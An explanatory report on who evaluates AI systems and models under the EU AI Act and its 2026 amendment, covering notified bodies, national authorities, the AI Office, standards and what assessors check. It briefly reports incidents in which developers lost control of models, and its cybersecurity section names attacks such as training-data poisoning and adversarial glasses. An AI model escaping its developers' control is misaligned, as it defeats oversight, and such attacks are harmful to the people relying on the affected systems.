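# Who evaluates AI systems under the EU AI Act: notified bodies, AI safety institutes and the AI Office

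## Who evaluates AI under the AI Act, and who oversees the evaluators?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages up to August 2028. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and apps that make fake nude images of real people without their consent. It sets strict requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment and medicine, and a separate chapter covers the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Most other AI faces light duties or none. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of the Act in July 2026 and postponed others. This report calls it the 2026 amendment.

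The AI Act splits the job of checking AI for compliance among the companies that develop it, private certifiers, national authorities and an office of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

### Systems and models

The division of labour depends on the distinction between AI systems and general-purpose AI models. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the amended definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. A chatbot that runs on one of these models is an AI system, and so is a program that uses the same model to sort job applications. One model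 can therefore be used in thousands of systems, most of them made by companies that had no part in training it.

How strict the rules are for an AI system depends mainly on its use. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or the safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under existing product law (Annex I of the Act), or if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples that include AI in robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers. The rules for models depend on capability, and the most capable models can pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the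 harms the Commission has in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The two sets of rules have different origins. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) includes a timeline, updated by its research service in October 2026, which shows that the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later. The high-risk rules use a method of checking that the EU had applied to products for years, while the chapter on models has its own arrangements.

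### The product-safety method

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, trace the method for assessing high-risk systems to the New Legislative Framework, a pair of EU laws from 2008 that set a common pattern for product rules. Toys, lifts and radio equipment already follow this pattern. The Commission wanted to avoid checking a product twice, once as a product and once as AI, and fitting the AI Act to the same framework lets one assessment cover both. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, so they know the system first-hand and have a professional stake in it.

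The method has five steps, and a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would go through them as follows.

1. The law states what the software must achieve. The requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and the Act words them generally.
2. Technical standards turn those general words into something an engineer can measure. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal cites such a standard, it is a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it enjoys a presumption that it complies with the requirements the standard covers.
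3. The company goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that the system meets the requirements. For applicant-ranking software the company does this itself; for some biometric systems and many regulated products an outside body takes part.
4. The company affixes the CE marking, by which it declares that the system conforms. The mark is the company's own statement and not a permit from a public authority.
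5. After the sale, national authorities check systems on the market and can order the company to correct or withdraw them.

No public authority normally approves a high-risk system before it goes on sale. The state relies on an assessment by the company or its certifier, and on its own power to intervene later. This approach also depends heavily on standards. Without them, the company and its certifier have only the law's general wording to work from, and each may interpret "an appropriate level of accuracy" differently.

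General-purpose models go through no such procedure and receive no certificate or CE marking. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for models. It points companies to the Code of Practice, published in 2025, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance. Following the code protects a company less than following a harmonised standard would, because, as the European Parliament notes, only the standard brings a presumption of conformity.

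### The evaluators

The provider is the company or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It tests its own product and writes the technical documentation that later evaluators rely on. For most uses listed in Annex III, it also carries out the entire conformity assessment.

A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. It is called "notified" because, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains, the state officially notifies the Commission and the other member states once it has verified and designated the body. The body charges its fees to the provider whose system it assesses.

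The notifying authority is the national authority that assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. Each member state must have at least one, and it must have no conflicts of interest with the bodies it supervises. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 28 AI Act Notifying authorities* allows a member state to leave the assessing and monitoring to its national accreditation body. Each country has one such body, a non-profit public organisation that uses international standards to attest that certifiers, inspectors and laboratories are competent for stated tasks. Accreditation is the preferred way for a notified body to prove its technical competence, though not the only one.

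A market surveillance authority, usually a national regulator, checks AI systems once they are on the market. It can demand documents, order corrections and take a system off the market. The European Data Protection Supervisor has this role for AI that EU institutions use.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, is the only body that supervises general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendment, it is also the market surveillance authority for two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for regulated products and several public functions. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If a system in either group needs an outside assessment before sale, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment but must entrust the work to a notified body. The provider pays that body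 directly, although it acts on the Commission's behalf.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission appointed the members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They may not work for a provider or have a contract with one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and it advises on how to classify and evaluate models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

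External evaluators are organisations independent of the provider that test a general-purpose model for systemic risk, normally by agreement with the provider and with the access it grants. AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, do similar testing for governments and research how to improve it. The Act assigns these institutes no task of their own, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

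| Evaluator | What it evaluates | Before or after release | Legal power | Who pays it | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its own systems and models | Both | Declares conformity and affixes the CE marking (high-risk systems) | Itself | Notified body in some cases; market surveillance authority; AI Office |
| Notified body | Some high-risk systems and the provider's quality management | Before, with later audits | Grants, refuses or withdraws certificates | The provider | Notifying authority |
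| Notifying authority | Notified bodies and applicants | Before designation and throughout it | Designates bodies; restricts or withdraws designation | The member state | The member state; the Commission can investigate doubts about a notified body |
| Accreditation body | Competence of certifiers and laboratories | Before accreditation and throughout it | Grants or withdraws accreditation | Largely the bodies it accredits | The member state; peer review by other accreditation bodies |
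| Market surveillance authority | AI systems on the market | After | Orders correction, withdrawal or recall; penalties under national law | The member state | The member state; national courts |
| AI Office | General-purpose models; certain AI systems | Mainly after | Requests information, evaluates, orders corrections, fines | EU budget; can reclaim some costs from operators that break the rules | The Commission, of which it is part; EU Court of Justice |
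| Scientific panel | Systemic risks and evaluation methods | Mainly after | Alerts and advice only | The Commission; member states may pay for advice they request | The Commission |
| External evaluator | General-purpose models, for systemic risk | Mainly before | None; works by agreement | Often the provider | No dedicated authority |
| AI safety institute | The most capable models | Both | None under the Act | Its government | Its government |

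Notified bodies receive the most oversight. A notifying authority monitors them, an accreditation body may have assessed their competence, and the Commission can investigate doubtful cases. Even so, Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. External evaluators that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities go through no comparable appointment process, although the possible harm is greater.

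In November 2026, three advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The groups campaign for stricter enforcement, but their description fits the law, under which the provider does the first evaluation of its own model. The AI Office can also run evaluations itself, but the letter casts doubt on whether it has the means to do so often enough to catch a wrong declaration.

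### The timetable, and why the high-risk rules are late

The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. On 24 August 2026, it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including their number and what the companies had changed in response. National authorities also began enforcing the Act in August 2026, but for now they can enforce only the bans and some transparency duties.

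The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The amendment that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would have started to apply.

The lawmakers explained in the amendment's preamble that the technical standards, the national authorities and the national arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. They argued that applying the rules on the original date would have raised companies' costs more than was justified.

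The record on standards supports them. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, had appeared by the European Parliament's count of October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The delay also affects who evaluates AI systems. Providers of certain biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they fully apply harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications; otherwise, most of them must use a notified body. A shortage of standards therefore means more work for notified bodies, which would also have fewer standards to assess systems against.

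The delay in setting up national authorities is harder to excuse, since the rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies have applied since August 2025 and the amendment did not postpone them. Member states were supposed to have notifying authorities, which designate the notified bodies, in place a year before the first certificates could be required.

The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. According to the preamble, the Commission should have standards and guidance in place "in due time", which sets no deadline. The delay also means that more systems may never be evaluated under the Act, because the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. A company that first sells its applicant-ranking software in November 2027 can go on selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment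 under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

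## Which AI systems need an outside assessment before sale, and who checks the rest?

Article 43 of the Act determines whether a high-risk system that first goes on sale after the new dates must pass an outside assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendment rewrote only one paragraph of that article, the one on regulated products. Most Annex III uses need no outside assessment. Biometric systems and regulated products often do, though providers can sometimes avoid one by following harmonised standards.

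| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Who checks it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | National market surveillance authority |
| Biometric system for most customers | The provider, if it fully applies standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | National market surveillance authority |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities | As above, but a public authority takes the notified body's place | The same public authority |
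| Medical devices and other products in Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | The authority for that product |
| Machinery, cars, trains and other products in Annex I, Section B | Whoever the product law requires; Article 43 does not apply | The authority for that product |
| Biometric system that a model developer builds on its own model | The provider, if it fully applies standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body acting for the Commission | AI Office |

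### Uses that the provider assesses alone

The provider carries out the whole assessment for seven of the eight headings in Annex III: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance), law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. The Act calls this procedure internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system (its documented rules for designing, testing and monitoring its products) meets the Act's requirements, then examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies. No notified body takes part, even where no harmonised standard exists.

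A company that sells software for filtering CVs does not need outside approval before sale, even though the tool is high-risk because Annex III lists the filtering of job applications. The company assesses the tool itself through internal control, signs a declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility, and must keep that declaration for ten years. It also affixes the CE marking and registers itself and the tool in an EU database. The first outside check may happen only after employers have started using the tool, or may never happen. A model developer that builds such a tool on its own model takes the same steps before sale, but the AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises the tool afterwards.

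At an earlier stage, the provider also decides whether the high-risk rules apply. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that relies on this exception must record its reasons before sale and register the system. The 2026 amendment shortened the register entry, but lawmakers kept the duty to register because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

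A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, the changes that the provider described in its original documentation do not count as substantial modifications. This gives providers a reason to describe expected changes broadly.

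### Biometric systems

The remaining heading in Annex III is biometrics. It covers remote identification (such as matching faces in a crowd against a database), emotion recognition, and systems that sort people by sensitive attributes inferred from biometric data. It does not cover systems that only confirm that a traveller matches their passport photo.

A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal control and a notified body. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself, for example if the standards organisations miss their deadline and the Commission expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period. A provider that has applied neither, or only part of a standard, must use a notified body. If the Official Journal published a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only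 for the restricted part.

Suppose a company sells remote face recognition to a stadium operator in a country where the law permits it. The only standard so far covers quality management, but not requirements such as accuracy and training data. So as things stand, the company must use a notified body, and it may choose any that is designated for such systems. If the missing standards appear before the rules start in December 2027, and the company follows them in full, it can assess the same software itself, under a procedure called internal control. This makes some sense because a detailed standard leaves less to the provider's judgement. But the provider also judges whether it has followed the standard, and nobody else verifies that before sale.

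When a biometric system for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The member state must give that role to its data protection authority or to another authority appointed under the same conditions, as Osborne Clarke's text shows. The European Data Protection Supervisor fills this role for EU institutions. A public authority has one advantage over a private certifier, which is that it has no customers to lose. However, the same authority supervises the system after sale, so if something goes wrong it may have to find fault with its own assessment.

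This public check applies only to biometric systems, and only when the procedure with a notified body applies. A provider that fully applies the standards may therefore assess even a police face-recognition system itself. Providers also assess the other police and migration tools in Annex III themselves, including lie detectors, software that estimates the risk of reoffending and systems that help officials examine asylum claims. A system for identifying people at the border could fall under both the biometric and migration headings, and Article 43 has no rule for the overlap. The biometric procedure seems more likely to apply, because the provision on it names immigration authorities.

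A market surveillance authority may also authorise the use of a system before its assessment is complete. It may do so only for a limited time, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health, and only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. In an emergency, the police may start using a system first and request authorisation during or after the use. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and discard all the results.

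### Regulated products

For most products in Annex I, the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the procedure that the product's own law prescribes, which also covers the provider's quality management. Eleven product laws, including those on medical devices, have worked this way since the 2026 amendment.

The AI must first count as high-risk, and the amendment narrowed that category. A product now qualifies only if the reason it needs an outside assessment is a risk to health or safety. AI used only for convenience, user assistance, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

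An infusion pump might have an AI component that detects a dangerous dose and stops the flow. This is a safety component because it is meant to prevent harm to the patient. If medical device law requires an outside assessment of the pump, the component is high-risk, and the notified body that assesses the pump also checks the component against the AI Act. A component that only sorts the pump's usage records would not be high-risk on this ground. If the pump needed no outside assessment, neither would its safety component.

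Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without a notified body, if it has applied harmonised standards for that product. The amended Article 43 keeps this option for products with a high-risk AI component, provided that the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements for high-risk systems. Until those exist, a manufacturer that used to assess its own product will need a notified body once it adds high-risk AI, despite the lawmakers' assurance that AI alone does not force a manufacturer to use an outside assessor.

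Under the amendment, a system that is both a regulated product and a listed use, such as a medical device that recognises emotions, follows the product law's procedure. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that the corresponding AI Act requirements can be limited for those products.

The amendment took machinery, such as industrial robots, out of this arrangement by moving it from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already contained cars, trains, aircraft and marine equipment. Very little of the AI Act applies directly to Section B products, and Article 43 does not apply at all. Lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the 2023 Machinery Regulation. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, when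 the high-risk rules start for other products. Until machinery law has its own standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those made under the AI Act. Certifiers of robots will work under machinery law, and how strictly they examine the AI will depend on how the Commission words the new requirements.

### Systems under the AI Office

Article 75(1e), which the amendment added, sets out the special procedure for high-risk systems that are under the AI Office's exclusive supervision and need an outside assessment. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. The Commission appears to choose the notified body, whereas the provider chooses it under the ordinary procedure.

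Very few systems will go through this procedure. Article 43 requires an outside assessment only for some biometric systems and some regulated products. Among systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the exceptions in Article 75(1) remove every product covered by Annex I. That leaves only biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied standards or common specifications.

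The exceptions do not apply to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. An emotion-recognition feature in a large social network could need this kind of assessment, and medical software built into a platform could too, in principle. Neither is likely to be common, and the number of biometric cases will fall further once the standards appear.

Helpline software that infers from callers' voices whether they are angry would qualify if a model developer built it on its own model. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban does not cover these callers because they are customers. The software is still high-risk because it recognises emotions from biometric data and none of the exceptions applies. If the developer has not fully followed the standards, it must apply to the Commission, and a notified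 body assesses the software on the Commission's behalf. If the developer has fully followed them, it may assess the software itself, and the AI Office supervises the software afterwards. If another company built the same software on a licensed model, it would choose its own notified body and answer to a national authority.

The amendment leaves one conflict unresolved when a model developer sells face recognition to the police. Article 43 gives the notified body's role to a national authority, while Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible, and neither provision refers to the other's arrangement for this case.

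### What authorities can demand after the sale

For a self-assessed system, the market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to look at the evidence. The responsible authority depends on how the system is used. Financial supervisors oversee systems that banks and other financial institutions use in their services. Data protection authorities, or bodies appointed under the same conditions, oversee systems used in policing, migration and justice.

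The authority has a right to full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system. It can obtain the data remotely, for instance through a software interface. It may request only what it needs for its task, and must keep trade secrets confidential. With a CV-screening tool, an inspector could check whether older applicants or women were missing from the training data, and check the provider's reported error rates against the test data.

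Source code is harder to obtain. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, the authority must give reasons for its request, need the code to assess whether the system conforms, and have already exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. This restriction may matter less than it seems for many AI systems, because a trained model's behaviour depends heavily on its data and learned parameters, which the code alone does not reveal.

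Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also request testing of a high-risk system. Since the 2026 amendment, they request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider if necessary. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone's rights have been infringed, the requesting authority can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. The market surveillance authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the requesting authority closely.

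A national authority checking an AI system may need information about the underlying general-purpose model, made by a different company. If the authority has made every appropriate effort and still cannot get the information, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Without this rule, a company selling a recruitment tool could respond to questions about the model by saying that only the model's developer knows the answers.

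An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. If the system fails, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within no more than 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, and if nobody does, the measure counts as justified. If one of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. If it sides with the authority, every member state must take suitable measures.

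Authorities can order changes to a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people. They can also reclassify a system as high-risk if its provider wrongly declared that it wasn't, and the provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

These powers are extensive, but authorities need a reason to use them. They depend on providers for much of the information that would give them one. Providers have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Serious incidents include infringements of laws protecting fundamental rights, so a provider would have to report discrimination by a CV tool, but only after noticing it and connecting it to the tool. The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises. When a national authority asks the Office to look into one of these systems, the Office must say within four months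 whether it will act.

### Should more systems need an outside assessment?

One argument for wider outside assessment is that the Act treats biometric systems more strictly than others, and the harm at stake doesn't easily explain the difference. Where standards are missing, the provider of a CV-screening tool may assess its own system against the general requirements, but the provider of a face-recognition system may not, even though the same requirements apply to both. Software that helps officials decide an asylum claim can affect a person far more than software that guesses a caller's mood, but only the mood software may need an outside assessor.

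Checks after sale are also less likely to catch these harms. A hospital notices when a medical pump fails and hurts a patient, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by software usually sees only the rejection. She has little basis for a complaint, and the authority has no obvious reason to investigate. For police and migration tools, the register entries are in a non-public section of the EU database, so journalists and campaigners cannot use them to find systems worth examining.

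The argument against outside assessment is that it costs money and there are too few assessors. The 2026 amendment's preamble says the compliance burden is heavier than expected and notes that most EU companies are small or medium-sized, but it gives no figure for the cost of an assessment. A small software company would have to pay an assessor and wait its turn before selling anything. If many companies had to do this in late 2027, a shortage of assessors could keep good products off the market along with bad ones.

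Besides being short of staff, certifiers can assess only the types of system for which a state has designated them, and the amendment contains the official list of types. Its codes cover the product laws and, from the list of uses, the three kinds of biometric system, but not recruitment, credit or education, so a certifier cannot currently be designated specifically for CV-screening tools. The shortage is partly a result of the law, since certifiers have little reason to train people for assessments that nobody has to buy. The lack of assessors is therefore a good argument against extending the requirement suddenly, but a weaker one against an extension announced years ahead.

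Under Article 43(6), the Commission can make such a change without a new law. It can require providers of systems under the other seven headings to have a notified body carry out all or part of the assessment. It must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces risks, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

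The first of these considerations requires evidence that does not yet exist. The duty to carry out internal control for Annex III systems starts in December 2027, and the Commission must report on its use of this power by about November 2028. By then it will have less than a year of experience, mostly with systems too new for many people to have discovered any faults.

The Commission has the power to require only parts of the assessment, so it could start smaller. It could, for instance, have notified bodies audit the provider's quality management and let the provider examine each system's documentation. It could also begin with tools that public authorities use to decide asylum claims or welfare benefits. The people affected by those tools usually cannot take their case elsewhere, and a limited start would need far fewer assessors than extending the requirement to every recruitment and credit-scoring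 product in the EU.

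## What does a notified body examine?

Under the procedure in Annex VII, a notified body reviews how a company designs and tests its software, and then whether the software meets the Act's requirements. Most of the evidence comes from the company, and the notified body has to run its own tests only if the company's tests do not satisfy it.

One example is the stadium's face-recognition system, which compares visitors at the gates with photographs of banned fans. Its developer needs a notified body as long as most of the harmonised standards are missing.

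### Quality management

The developer applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another. Under Annex VII, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the developer submits the documentation of its quality management system, a list of all the AI systems it covers, and the technical documentation for each.

The assessors check the quality management system against Article 17. They look for written procedures for designing and verifying the software, for testing it before, during and after development, for collecting, labelling and storing data, and for managing later changes. If the developer has not fully applied harmonised standards, its documents must explain how else it will meet the requirements. An assessor might pick one released version of the software and ask who approved it and which tests it failed before release.

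One approval can cover several products. If the developer wants to change its procedures or add a product, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether the approval still holds.

Under the 2026 amendment, many small and medium-sized providers may meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, and notified bodies must accept a shorter documentation form that the Commission is to draw up. The amendment states that the required level of protection stays the same, so an assessor who needs more information than the short form provides will have to ask for it.

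The notified body also examines each system, because a developer can follow good procedures faithfully and still sell software that often confuses one dark-skinned visitor with another.

### Documents, data, tests and the model

The developer submits a second application for this examination. The technical documentation describes the system's logic, its main design choices and the trade-offs behind them. It explains where the training images came from and who labelled them. It also includes signed and dated reports of the test results, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, and the reasons the chosen performance measures are suitable.

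Like a market surveillance authority, the notified body is entitled to full access to the training, validation and test data, as far as it needs them. An assessor can then check whether the same people appear in both the training and the test images. If they do, the test results will overstate how well the system performs on people it was not trained on.

Data protection rules may limit how well a notified body can check for bias. To find out whether a system makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups, the developer may need to record people's ethnicity. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, allows this only if no other party gets access to the sensitive data and the developer deletes them once it has corrected the bias. This is hard to reconcile with the notified body's right to full access, and the Act does not specify which rule prevails. An assessor may also be unable to repeat a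 bias test because the developer has already deleted the ethnicity labels.

If the evidence is incomplete, the notified body can ask the developer for more evidence or further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. For example, if the developer tested its software only on well-lit portraits, the notified body could film volunteers walking through a stadium gate on a rainy evening and see how many the system recognises. But if the notified body accepts the developer's tests, it doesn't have to run its own, so a certificate can be based entirely on the developer's test results.

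A notified body can get access to the model itself, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), only as a last resort. It must give reasons for its request, need the access to assess conformity, and have exhausted all other reasonable means. Assessors can learn a great deal without the parameters by feeding the system images and recording its answers. With the parameters, they can also calculate which small changes to an image would fool the system, finding weaknesses that trial and error might miss. But they have to show that the ordinary tests are insufficient before they can see what those tests missed.

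A developer that licensed its face-matching model from another company may not hold the model's parameters. Article 25 requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the developer needs to comply with the Act. If the agreement doesn't cover the notified body's requests, the developer could be unable to complete the assessment.

### What the assessors must judge

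*Data quality.* The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place where the customer will use the system. For the stadium, the assessors would check whether the images show people of the same ages and skin colours as its visitors, photographed from the height of the gate cameras and in similar light. They would also check how the developer looked for bias and what it did about any it found.

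The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The developer must state that level in the instructions for use, along with the method used to measure it. The assessors check whether the figures are correct and whether the level is good enough for the system's purpose.

*Robustness.* The system should keep working despite errors, faults and unexpected conditions, such as a dirty lens or a crowd wearing scarves. If it continues to learn after sale, the developer must guard against feedback loops. For instance, a system that added every match to its stored photographs could learn from wrong matches and repeat them with more confidence.

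*Cybersecurity.* The developer must protect the system against ordinary intruders and, where appropriate, against attacks specific to AI. For example, an attacker might slip manipulated pictures into the training data, wear patterned glasses that make the system mistake them for someone else, or try to extract private information from the model. If a product also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, and meets that law's requirements, it counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

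*Human oversight.* The people using the system must be able to understand its limits, ignore its output and stop it. For remote face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though the law may exempt police and border authorities. The assessors can verify that the software supports this double check and that the instructions explain it. They cannot tell from the developer's documents whether two stewards on a busy match day will look at each picture or just press "confirm".

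Some duties, such as logging, are easier to check. The face-recognition system must record when each use starts and ends, which database it searched, which images led to a match and who verified the result. An assessor can run the system for an hour and see whether the log contains all of this.

### Why "appropriate accuracy" needs a standard

An assessor must decide what to measure and how much error to allow before testing a system for "an appropriate level of accuracy". Face-recognition software, for example, gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed matches.

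Suppose 40,000 people attend a football match, 20 of whom are banned. At one setting, the system wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other visitors and misses one banned fan in ten, so it would flag about 40 innocent people and 18 banned ones. At a stricter setting, it wrongly flags one in 10,000 but misses three banned fans in ten, so it would flag about four innocent people and 14 banned ones. The right setting depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed banned fan, which engineers can't determine by measurement.

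A single accuracy figure doesn't help much either. At the first setting, the system classifies about 99.9% of visitors correctly. A system that never raised an alarm would score higher, at about 99.95%, because almost no visitors are banned.

A standard can specify which errors to count, for which groups of people and in what conditions, and it can set a limit or a method for choosing one. Without a standard, the developer proposes its own measure and limit, and the assessors decide whether both are convincing. Two notified bodies could therefore examine the same software and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. The lawmakers saw this problem, and Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

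Even a finished standard may leave some decisions to the assessors. If it prescribes how to measure false alarms without setting a maximum, assessors can compare results from different developers but must still decide how many false alarms are too many.

### The standards in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. The Official Journal has cited one of them so far, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft). It sets requirements for the quality management systems of AI system providers in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The two organisations approved it in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, took part from the start and pressed for clear requirements. The Commission decision that cites the standard has applied since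 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation.

It is unclear whether following EN 18286 gives a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Article 40 grants the presumption for the requirements on AI systems themselves, and the European Commission's request for standards likewise refers to Articles 9 to 15. However, a paragraph that the 2026 amendment added to Article 40 refers to a presumption for both those articles and the group that includes Article 17, so lawmakers seem to have assumed that it covers quality management. Either way, a notified body would need a good reason to reject a management system that follows the cited standard.

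Some companies already follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. But the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final text of the Act, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

The other standards were still drafts in July 2026, when Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed where each of them stood.

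| Draft | Subject | Stage on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Public consultation until 16 July |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation finished; committee working through comments before a new vote |
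| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

After the consultation, the drafters deal with the comments, the national members vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission assesses it before citing it. EN 18286 took about four months from approval to citation. At that pace, drafts sent out for consultation by the summer of 2026 could be ready before the Annex III rules start in December 2027, if the comments don't force major changes. The drafts on bias and data quality have the least time to spare, and a face-recognition assessment depends heavily on both. The Danish list gave no date for a general standard on accuracy and robustness.

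The stadium system's developer must describe in detail how it met any requirement for which no cited standard exists, and list any other standards it used.

Whoever writes these standards also helps decide what levels of accuracy and bias are acceptable, which is partly a political question. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

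### Certificate, refusal and appeal

If the system meets the requirements, the notified body must issue a certificate. The certificate states the conclusions of the examination and any conditions for its validity, and must contain the information others need to evaluate the system and control it in use. The developer adds the notified body's identification number to the CE marking and uploads a copy of the certificate to the EU database.

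If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. It also informs its notifying authority and the other notified bodies, so a developer can't easily hide the refusal when applying to another one.

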